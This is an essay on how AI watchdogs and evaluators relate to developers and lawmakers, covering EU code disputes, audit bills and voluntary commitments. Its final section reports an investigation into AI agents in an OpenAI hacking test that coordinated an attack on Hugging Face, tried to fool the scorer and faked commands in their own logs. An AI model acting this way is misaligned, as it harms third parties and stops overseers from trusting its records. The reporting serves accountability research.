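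That phrase was a little unkind to the groups that stayed, which wanted much the same protections and thought they could still get some of them. They had some reason to think so. WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video and technology, called the final code a significant step towards embedding fundamental rights in the governance of these models in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It also objected to the closed-door process officials had held with industry during the drafting.

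Industry groups also complained, saying the code was too restrictive. Companies have every reason to complain about any text that binds them, so complaints from both sides don't show that the drafters struck a fair balance.

The invitation to help with drafting caused the split between Reporters Without Borders and those who stayed, since without it there would have been no drafting role to leave. But the split was a mild disagreement over tactics.

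### Waiting for the Advisory Forum

A year later European groups complained that they had no seat. The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum of companies, researchers and civil society groups to advise the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, where member states are represented. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later the AI Office had named no members and set no date for its first meeting.

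In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individual researchers wrote to the head of the AI Office in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They argued that without the forum, officials settled many questions among themselves, and a group needed contacts in Brussels to influence them. Groups that work with the people most affected by AI often lack such contacts. The signatories also said that uncertain funding made it hard to keep staff available for a body that might meet at any time.

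The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which coordinated the letter, complained more sharply that officials had discussed amendments to the Act in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives (*The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, 2026).

Four of the organisations (ARTICLE 19, Avaaz, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and ECNL itself) had also signed the 2025 protest over the code, but were still willing to take part after a frustrating year. Access Now also signed, although it had walked out of the Partnership on AI. These decisions are consistent because the Partnership tried to persuade companies to behave better, while the forum advises officials who enforce a law.

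The Commission announced the members on 1 June in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It chose 174 from more than 700 applications, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026) reported before the first meeting on 19 June. The letter may have led the Commission to act sooner, but the appointments came five weeks later and could equally have been in preparation already. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* pointed out that the delay had left civil society without structured input on guidelines officials were working on in the first half of 2026, such as those on high-risk systems.

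Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have seats too, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*. At the forum's second meeting, on 16 November, members elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for the rest. The second post went to Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Centre had signed the April letter protesting against the forum's absence.

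So far the forum has united watchdogs more than it has divided them, because they could all object to its lack of members. The selection of members could still divide them, since more than 500 applicants did not get in. If members cannot tell the others what they learn there, the division between insiders and outsiders that the signatories complained of may reappear between members and non-members.

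### Evaluators and campaigners for a halt

The dispute between evaluators and people who want AI development stopped is more serious. Both sides often have the same fear, that advanced AI could kill everyone, and some draw on the same donors. But some campaigners for a halt believe that evaluators do more harm than good. They argue as follows:

1. Tests make people safer only if somebody has to act on the results. Apollo Research's own account of how its work helps assumes that regulations demand outside audits and action when an audit finds something worrying. According to the critics, no such regulations exist, and no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to hold back a model.
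2. Testing puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. It lets a developer continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. When experts warn of extinction and cannot agree on how to prevent it, the developer should have to prove that its work is safe before going on.
3. Evaluators are not independent. Developers control their access and impose confidentiality, and people move between the two kinds of organisation. When an evaluator doesn't mention extinction, officials may take its silence as a sign that nothing is urgent.
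4. Evaluations therefore use up money and talent, and give developers good publicity in return for very little. Donors and staff should turn to campaigning for a ban.

Evaluators and their defenders answer the first premise by pointing to laws in Europe, California and New York, and to the safety chapter of the European code, which calls for outside evaluation. They also say that legislators find it much easier to require a test that already exists, because a law requiring a new one would have to wait for someone to invent it.

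Events have weakened the first premise further. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that American officials made OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 after judging its capabilities too similar to those of models they had already restricted. An outside judgement about a model's capabilities can now stop a release. But no non-governmental evaluator has the officials' power to stop one, so the critics can fairly say that evaluators still depend on someone else to act.

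Evaluators reply that they did not decide who bears the burden of proof. A company may generally do what no law forbids, and somebody has to persuade legislators to change that. American drug companies did not have to prove that a new drug works until 1962, after decades of weaker laws and a public scandal. This argument is a good answer to the accusation that testing reversed the burden of proof. It is less reassuring as a plan, because a country can pass a better drug law after a disaster, but the campaigners are worried about an AI disaster that kills everyone.

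The third premise is the strongest. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has acknowledged in an interview that METR's early work did not amount to meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements limited what it could say. Evaluators answer that some movement of staff is unavoidable because few people understand these systems, and that critics should judge evaluators by their work rather than their connections. The terms of access have since improved, especially METR's at Anthropic, but the developer still decides who gets access.

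The conclusion also assumes that the money and talent would otherwise go into campaigning. An engineer who enjoys designing tests might join a developer instead, and then the campaign for a ban would gain nothing. The campaign more plausibly loses money when a donor chooses between two grants, though nobody has measured either effect.

Whether evaluations alarm or reassure officials is just as uncertain. A finding that a model cannot yet help anyone build a weapon may lead a busy official to stop worrying, even if next year's model can. Suppressing the finding for that reason would be dishonest, but an evaluator could say how soon it might be out of date. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, gave people who want a slowdown some of their best evidence.

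Cooperation with developers deepened this split but did not cause it. If evaluators had guaranteed access and complete freedom to publish, critics would have much less reason to question their independence, but would still object that no law makes developers prove their models safe. The accusation that evaluators work for the companies is the one most likely to damage trust between the two camps, and it could undo any benefit evaluators get from looking moderate beside more radical groups.

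### The employees' letter of July 2026

For a few weeks in the summer, people with very different views of developers supported the same cause. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit.

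The signatories worried that AI systems would soon do much of the work of building their successors, and that progress would outrun anyone's ability to control the result. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing this work, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

Two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, gave the letter "organizational support", a phrase quoted by The Stanford Review, a student publication. The phrase could mean that they drafted the text, recruited signatories or just ran the website. This support did not give them a dual role as defined here, because they were helping developers' employees make a public demand, not reviewing the developers.

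Outside groups reacted warmly. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that people should take such agreement among bitter rivals seriously as a warning. David Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, said it would be "insane" to hand AI development over to systems that nobody had clearly aligned. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause.

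The letter's vagueness probably helped it gain support. Many of the employees would not have signed a demand for an immediate halt, but people who want a halt and people who only want the option of one can both ask for better tools. It also made the letter easy to sign, especially for an executive whose company did not have to change anything. Encode and Guidelight helped produce a common demand, but it did not resolve the main dispute.

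### The charge of a single network

The Stanford Review described the letter as part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a compulsory slowdown. It said a network of donors, non-profits, researchers and politicians had exploited the Hugging Face attack. Its account also included METR and Redwood's investigation, Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month with a public warning.

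Many of the ties it lists are the kind that leave public records, such as jobs, grants and political donations. The table shows four groups of these ties as the Review reports them.

| Reported tie | What it could influence | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| **Grants:** Encode gets money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute; Redwood's large donors include both, along with Coefficient Giving | Which questions the groups work on | That a donor directed the letter or the investigation |
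| **Careers:** Guidelight's Page Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy; Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, used to work at Coefficient Giving | Shared assumptions about AI risk | That their employers acted on a common plan |
| **Political donations:** Guidelight's Steven Adler gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic mainly funds | Support for the same candidates and laws | That Anthropic pays or directs Guidelight |
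| **Timing:** The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his warning, and Encode's general counsel shared the post within 15 minutes | How widely the warning spread | That anyone had planned to exploit the Hugging Face attack |

The timing suggests that Coxon prepared his publicity, but many people who resign in protest speak to a journalist first. A premeditated campaign is an inference from these ties, and the Review does little to rule out a simpler explanation. People who have worried about AI for years tend to know one another, apply to the same donors and speak up at the same time when something alarming happens.

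It also matters how common such ties are. The Review names seven people at Guidelight, METR and Redwood and finds a tie for each, which in several cases includes an account on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site. If nine in ten people who work on severe AI risks have such a tie, seven picked at random would all have one about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If only half do, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The Review gives no figure for the field, so readers cannot tell whether its seven are unusual.

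The Review's article also misleadingly presents the letter as a call for the government to slow AI development, when the signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. The article prints no replies from the people it names. Under its published rules, METR takes no fees from developers and bars donations from their employees, which addresses part of the charge about money. No funding policy could address friendships or shared beliefs.

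Before the White House Accord, some Trump administration officials had a related suspicion of evaluators with ties to effective altruism. Their view mattered more than a student publication's because officials decide whom to consult, and they may stop consulting a group they regard as part of a faction, however good its tests are. The Accord's call for outside auditors suggests that this suspicion no longer leads the administration to reject evaluation altogether, though it may still affect which evaluators the administration trusts.

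Campaigners for a halt suspect evaluators of serving the developers, which would make their reports too soft, while the Review suspects them of serving a movement for a slowdown, which would make their reports too alarming. METR and Redwood admitted that they had worried about deterring developers while editing their report, which is some evidence of softness. Having a second team reread the same transcripts would reveal more about either fault than another list of people's former employers.

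Most of the ties predate the 2026 reviews, so cooperation mainly exposed them. Developers could still make the problem worse by inviting only evaluators from the same social circle. An evaluator with different donors and no friends at the companies would be useful even if it found the same things.

### Present harms and future risks

Shared beliefs also affect which dangers a review covers. Some researchers and rights groups object that AI safety work gives too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm that people already suffer. The 2025 letter on the European code, whose signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, quoted an international scientific report that called several harms from AI "already well established". These harms included scams, sexual abuse imagery, biased outputs and privacy violations.

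The signatories were particularly unhappy that the draft's main list of risks included loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but left out these familiar harms. They argued that developers might conclude that their models did not carry the missing risks or that the law did not require them to check.

Six years earlier, Metzinger and others on the EU expert group had written a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but not something to ignore. Klöver and Fanta report that two other members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in. The group cut it down to a footnote, which said that many members considered such risks "unrealistic".

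The two ethicists' threat to leave worked, unlike most such threats by watchdogs in voluntary schemes. The group was writing ethical guidelines and had few ethicists, so losing two well-known ones would have embarrassed it. The episode shows that critics of industry can remove each other's concerns from a text without help from companies.

Each side can accept the other's evidence. Abuse imagery has victims now, and investigators can count cases. A loss of control may never happen, but if it does, it may be too late to collect data and write a rule. A code could easily require developers to assess both kinds of harm.

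Safety groups and rights groups also had compatible demands during the drafting. Pulse-Z reported that a coalition including Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, wanted compulsory independent checks of AI models. The rights groups wanted outside assessors to look beyond the risks a developer had picked. Compulsory checks against a full list of risks would have met both demands, and the groups could have made them their shared minimum.

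Developers do not have to sign the code, and the rights groups feared that its chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink it so that more companies would. The chairs also had a model to copy in the companies' own safety frameworks, which evaluators such as METR had encouraged and which concentrated on catastrophic risks. The disagreement over which harms matter most is much older than the code, but when drafters want a short list that companies will accept, watchdog groups have to compete to get their concerns onto it.

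## Whether taking part delays binding rules

A watchdog that joins a voluntary process can do harm even if it keeps its independence and its allies. If its presence convinces legislators that the process works, they may delay a law that would have protected people better.

Legitimation is the credibility that a process gains from the people who take part in it. This is not wrong in itself, since a review by competent people deserves more trust than one by amateurs. In ethics washing, the charge that Metzinger made in Brussels, a company promotes ethics or safety work to look responsible but changes little about what it does. "Safety theater" means much the same. Amodei answered the charge of safety theater in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, saying that people could already verify some of Anthropic's claims but that others would depend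 on the future.

Companies won't admit that a safety programme is for show, so the best evidence is how they respond to its findings. A developer that invites an evaluator and withdraws a model after a bad report has earned some trust. If it instead ignores the report while praising the evaluator in a press release, the developer is engaging in ethics washing, even if the evaluator did honest work.

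A watchdog can give a process legitimacy without being co-opted. A group known for harsh criticism may even lend the process more credibility than a friendly group would, so protecting an evaluator's independence does not prevent this.

### The case for staying out

The argument against taking part has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When respected groups take part in a voluntary process, more people trust it.
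2. People who trust the process see less need for a law.
3. The law would have protected the public better than the process does.
4. Taking part can therefore do more harm than good, even if every review is useful.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a law would do 10 units of good a year, and voluntary reviews do 2 a year until the law passes. If watchdogs refuse to take part, there are no reviews and the law passes after two years. Over ten years the public gets 8 × 10 = 80. If they take part and this delays the law by a year, the public gets three years of reviews and seven years of law:

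(3 × 2) + (7 × 10) = 76

The reviews helped every year they ran, but the public still ended up worse off. With these numbers, taking part does more good than harm only if it delays the law by less than six months.

### Whose trust a respected name can win

The clothing companies of 1998 valued the unions' names enough to keep citing their support after the unions had left. AI developers have similar reasons to mention METR or Apollo Research, but those names can also put off some audiences. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan attack from the right, claimed that the institutions Amodei wants to rely on are "directly controlled" by Anthropic, its investors and founders, or the effective altruism movement. That claim goes far beyond the shared donors and acquaintances that critics have documented, but a reader who believes it will trust a review less because METR took part.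 This matters for binding rules because a bill in Congress usually needs support from both parties.

The process also had little public trust to begin with. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the week before the Accord in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. A few respected evaluators may not change many of those people's minds, but they could have more influence on the smaller number of officials who follow AI closely and are looking for a reason to delay binding rules.

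### Voluntary programmes and the demand for law

The strongest evidence for the second premise comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how three groups that demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded to voluntary programmes in which companies restrained their own behaviour. The conservation organisation Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists.

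Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The effect on voters is less surprising than the effect on activists and officials, who presumably knew more about the subject.

Malhotra and colleagues studied pollution and similar problems, which are more familiar than the risks of advanced AI. They measured what people wanted, not whether a law passed, and legislators also hear from lobbyists and read about recent accidents. The programmes were the companies' own efforts, so the results do not show how much a watchdog's participation would add. If the finding about whole industries applies to AI, the Accord should reduce demand for law less than it would have if Microsoft and Amazon had signed.

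A similar experiment could test the argument about watchdogs. One group would read about a developer's safety programme, a second about the same programme with a respected evaluator involved, and a third about an evaluator that took part but said publicly that the programme could not replace a law. A comparison group would read about no programme. If the third group wanted a law as much as the comparison group did, this dual role would avoid most of the harm.

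Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, used an economic model and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. When a public regulator might step in, a company regulates itself to head off a law, and activists boycott it to make a law more likely. When no regulator will step in, activists gain from pushing the company to regulate itself.

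By that logic, joining a voluntary process does the least harm when a law has no chance of passing. That was roughly the situation in Washington for most of 2026, but it may be changing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected them to meet resistance from the White House. An evaluator that was right to take part in September may need to reconsider in the new year.

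So far, demand for regulation has grown alongside the voluntary measures. In August five Democratic senators pressed the administration about its voluntary reviews of new models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). That does not refute the second premise, which is about a process that people trust, because the senators thought the reviews were unpredictable and opaque. The summer's incidents also gave people a reason to want a law, and demand might have grown faster without any voluntary measures.

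The events of 29 September are just as hard to interpret. On the day Trump and the companies signed the Accord, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a federal review bill from Senator Mark Warner, who had been calling for compulsory government tests since July. Almost three weeks earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Cruz was working on a rival safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Cruz might well have blocked Warner's bill even without the Accord.

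### How voluntary practice can become law

Supporters of taking part argue that voluntary work gives legislators something to copy. Amodei has written that laws drafted too early risked creating pointless paperwork and missing the most important dangers. He thinks developers should first disclose their safety procedures and incidents, and legislators could then use that evidence to write better rules.

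Some laws have developed in roughly this way. In 2024 sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act then required the largest developers to publish them and to report serious incidents. In 2026 legislators moved on to outside review:

| | Outside review | Status | Supporters and critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois: SB 315** | Frontier developers must hire independent auditors | Passed; the duty had not begun by early December | Anthropic supported it |
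| **California: SB 813 and AB 1405** | The state designates and oversees organisations that verify AI risks | Law on audit standards passed in September; designation due to begin soon | Fathom championed the model |
| **Federal: FRONTIER Act** | Annual audits for large developers; continuing assessment by licensed verifiers for the largest | Introduced on 23 July; in a House committee in mid-September | Fathom and OpenAI support it; unions and consumer advocates rejected an earlier draft |

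Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, draw the main distinction between the state laws, which is that Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, while California decides who counts as a verifier. An official list of verifiers would help buyers and legislators judge a review, but it would not require developers to hire anyone.

The Illinois law is fairly good evidence that voluntary work does not always hold back legislation. Anthropic says it supported the bill in early 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face, so alarm over that attack cannot explain the company's support. It is harder to show that evaluators' voluntary work helped the bill pass. At most, legislators could require an outside audit more easily because there were already organisations that could attempt one.

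### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would have required audits twice a year for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and would have stopped states from passing new laws on how companies build AI models for at least three years. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

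The version introduced in July would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and have an independent auditor check every year that they follow it. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the verifier would judge whether following the plan as written would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when the company uses the model internally.

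This improves on the Accord, whose auditors check only whether a company's controls do what the company intended. The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

Fathom (2026) praised the bill for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work proves unreliable. It also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI also backs the bill. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs the House's work on AI, instead wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models, and has said that outside audits alone are not enough.

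Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supports outside evaluation but warned that it could become "a checkbox exercise". She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that evaluators also need agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a rule that companies must fix the problems evaluators find. Voluntary work can produce agreed measurements, but requiring companies to fix problems takes a law or a binding contract.

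*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. At the end of November, Stanton described American AI legislation as largely stalled.

The bill also shows that legislators who build on voluntary practice may copy its weaknesses. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check a large developer each year against a plan that the developer itself wrote. Watchdogs in Brussels complained of the same problem when drafters of the European code borrowed from companies' existing frameworks.

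If experience from voluntary reviews raises the value of the law in the invented example from 10 to 11 a year, taking part yields (3 × 2) + (7 × 11) = 83 over ten years, compared with 80 for refusing. But if the worst dangers arrive within four years, only the first four years count. Refusing then yields 2 × 10 = 20, and taking part yields (3 × 2) + 11 = 17. People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have more reason to worry about delay, even if they agree that everyone is learning something from the reviews.

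### A law that might be worse

The third premise is that the law would be a good one. In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared privately with a few congressional offices. It would require developers to test their models, publish reports and submit to outside evaluation. Companies could pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. As with the clothing monitors of 1998, an evaluator could still be lenient to win the next contract.

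Under the draft, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster. The disaster would have to threaten the lives or health of over 50 people, or threaten to cause losses above $1 billion, Business Today reported. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could stop a model by itself. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, so it could have cancelled the audits that Illinois had just made compulsory.

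Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that Anthropic's draft bill would let developers write and relax their own safety criteria, but welcomed the access it gave evaluators, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was not obvious that the bill would make people safer than no action at any level of government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways.

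Bullock also gave a reason for keeping the blocking power weak, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* noted that the administration banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But a court could review an emergency order soon after officials issued it, which would protect the company without making the public wait for a judge.

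Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws and make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators. His full reply appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, along with a long rebuttal.

The third premise is therefore true of some laws but not others. Compulsory audits with published results and a regulator able to act on them would do more than the Accord. A federal law that cancelled the state audits and replaced them with little could leave people with less protection than they have now. A watchdog that stays out of voluntary reviews to make a law more likely should say which law it wants.

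### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

On 30 November Amodei published an essay asking Congress for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or outside organisations they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Developers would also have to assess risks before training a model and give outside evaluators employee-like access. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and the government could block models that became more capable without becoming safer.

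In the essay, Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary promises could put the public at risk. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His position on state laws was a clear change from the October draft.

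Anthropic's chief executive already supported compulsory testing in November 2024. He said then that nothing really verified whether companies were following their own safety policies, and that public attention and concerned employees would not be enough, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024). In his case at least, taking part in voluntary schemes has not ended his public support for a law.

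Many people suspect his motives. David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies keep newcomers out. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of the industry's safety concerns are sincere but does not want the companies to form "a safety cartel", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

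Some of Amodei's proposals would clearly help Anthropic, such as stopping shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would hurt its Chinese rivals. Others would burden it, including the waiting period and continued liability. Le Pogam's objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, whose heaviest duties would fall only on very large companies. Start-ups that later grew past the threshold could still suffer if the few licensed verifiers were all busy.

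The October draft supports the suspicion more than anything in the essay does, because Anthropic privately offered legislators weaker terms than it had advocated in public. Cimino's explanation, that a draft bill doesn't list everything a company wants, is plausible, and a revised draft that matched the essay would support it. If the next draft still overrode state audits and let developers pay their own evaluators, the critics would have a much stronger case.

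### Whether a boycott would work

Watchdogs that accept the case for staying out could jointly refuse to review developers until the law requires such reviews. The usual reply is that developers would hire commercial auditors instead. The Accord makes this easy because it sets no qualifications for auditors, and Anthropic has already hired Faculty, a commercial evaluator.

In the invented example, suppose a commercial review does 1 unit of good a year instead of 2. If legislators find it just as reassuring, the law still takes three years and the public gets (3 × 1) + (7 × 10) = 73 units, less than the 76 from taking part. If legislators find it less reassuring and pass the law after two and a half years, the public gets (2.5 × 1) + (7.5 × 10) = 77.5 units, so the boycott does slightly better than taking part. But if the watchdogs' experience improved the law, taking part would still be better,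 at 83 units.

The reply therefore holds when a commercial auditor would reassure legislators about as much as the watchdog would, and the watchdog would do a better or more public job with the same access. It fails if legislators would not trust the commercial auditor, or if the watchdog's contract is so restrictive that its review would be no better than the auditor's. For example, if the contract bars the watchdog from publishing anything important, it gives up very little by refusing to take part.

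A boycott is probably most likely to succeed while evaluators are scarce, and it would need most of them to join. Evaluators with the best access, such as METR at Anthropic, would give up the most. A group could instead refuse only reviews below a minimum standard, which would keep some pressure on developers without abandoning the reviews that produce useful evidence.

The argument changes once a law requires outside review. When Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, developers will have to hire an auditor whether or not METR or Apollo Research approves of the law. By then, refusing the work would not bring the requirement forward, and could leave the audits to firms that ask fewer questions. Watchdogs could still campaign for a stricter law while carrying out the audits.

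## What watchdog cooperation has changed for developers

Watchdogs published reviews of AI developers before Illinois's audit requirement. Some worked inside a company's offices, and others used only public documents. Their reviews give some idea of how far a watchdog can hold a developer accountable before any law requires it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, provides a useful measure of accountability by dividing it into four elements: information about someone's conduct, questioning, judgement and consequences.

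Bovens counted bad publicity as a consequence, along with formal penalties such as fines. This standard is lenient, because it makes a company slightly accountable to every newspaper that might embarrass it. A stricter test is whether anyone could make a developer do something it did not want to do.

He also discussed ombudsmen and audit offices, which usually can't order a government agency to change anything but report to a parliament that can. An AI evaluator working by agreement with a developer can publish its findings too, but no parliament or regulator has to act on them.

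### Scoring companies from outside

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept their promises to the Biden administration. The companies were the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. None of them gave the researchers special access.

The research team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

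The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, so the average could not be higher than 5 × 66.7 ÷ 16 = 20.8%. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, so only the lower figure can be right.

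Companies also scored poorly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34.4%. Half scored zero, even though a company that offers rewards for finding flaws normally has good reason to advertise those rewards.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised public reporting under just one of the eight commitments, so some may have kept promises without saying so. A company might also have a good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

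High scores can mislead as well. The highest average score, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can identify them, but several companies passed automatically because they made no models that generate either. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them.

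The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. To make this easier to judge, the researchers recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they had done about it.

The study assessed and organised information that was already public, but it did not question anyone. In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review had asked the seven original signatories how they had kept their promises. Six replied, but Inflection did not, and the magazine had no way to make it answer.

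Scores can still be useful to campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite research on a similar index, which has rated technology and telecoms companies on users' rights since 2015. Interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups suggested that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information, but this does not show that the companies then behaved better.

### Six days at OpenAI

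METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on records that only OpenAI held, so nobody could have scored OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack from its website. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August, and METR published their findings on 26 August.

The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

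METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. To pass, each agent had to produce a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove it had broken in. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in, but they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to fool.

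The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. METR found faked commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small experiments. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to oversee AI systems by reading their logs. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own side of the attack.

The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The fuller set had 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

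The extra visits corrected at least one important mistake. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was the name of a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the last visit they learned that it was usually the name of a single agent, which had directed hundreds of others. If the work had ended after the two days first planned, the public might have read a different account of who organised the cheating.

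To check that the larger set was complete enough, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, though small parts of many transcripts were missing. A sample of 100 is big enough to support that kind of claim, because if 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the set, a random sample of that size would include none of them only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

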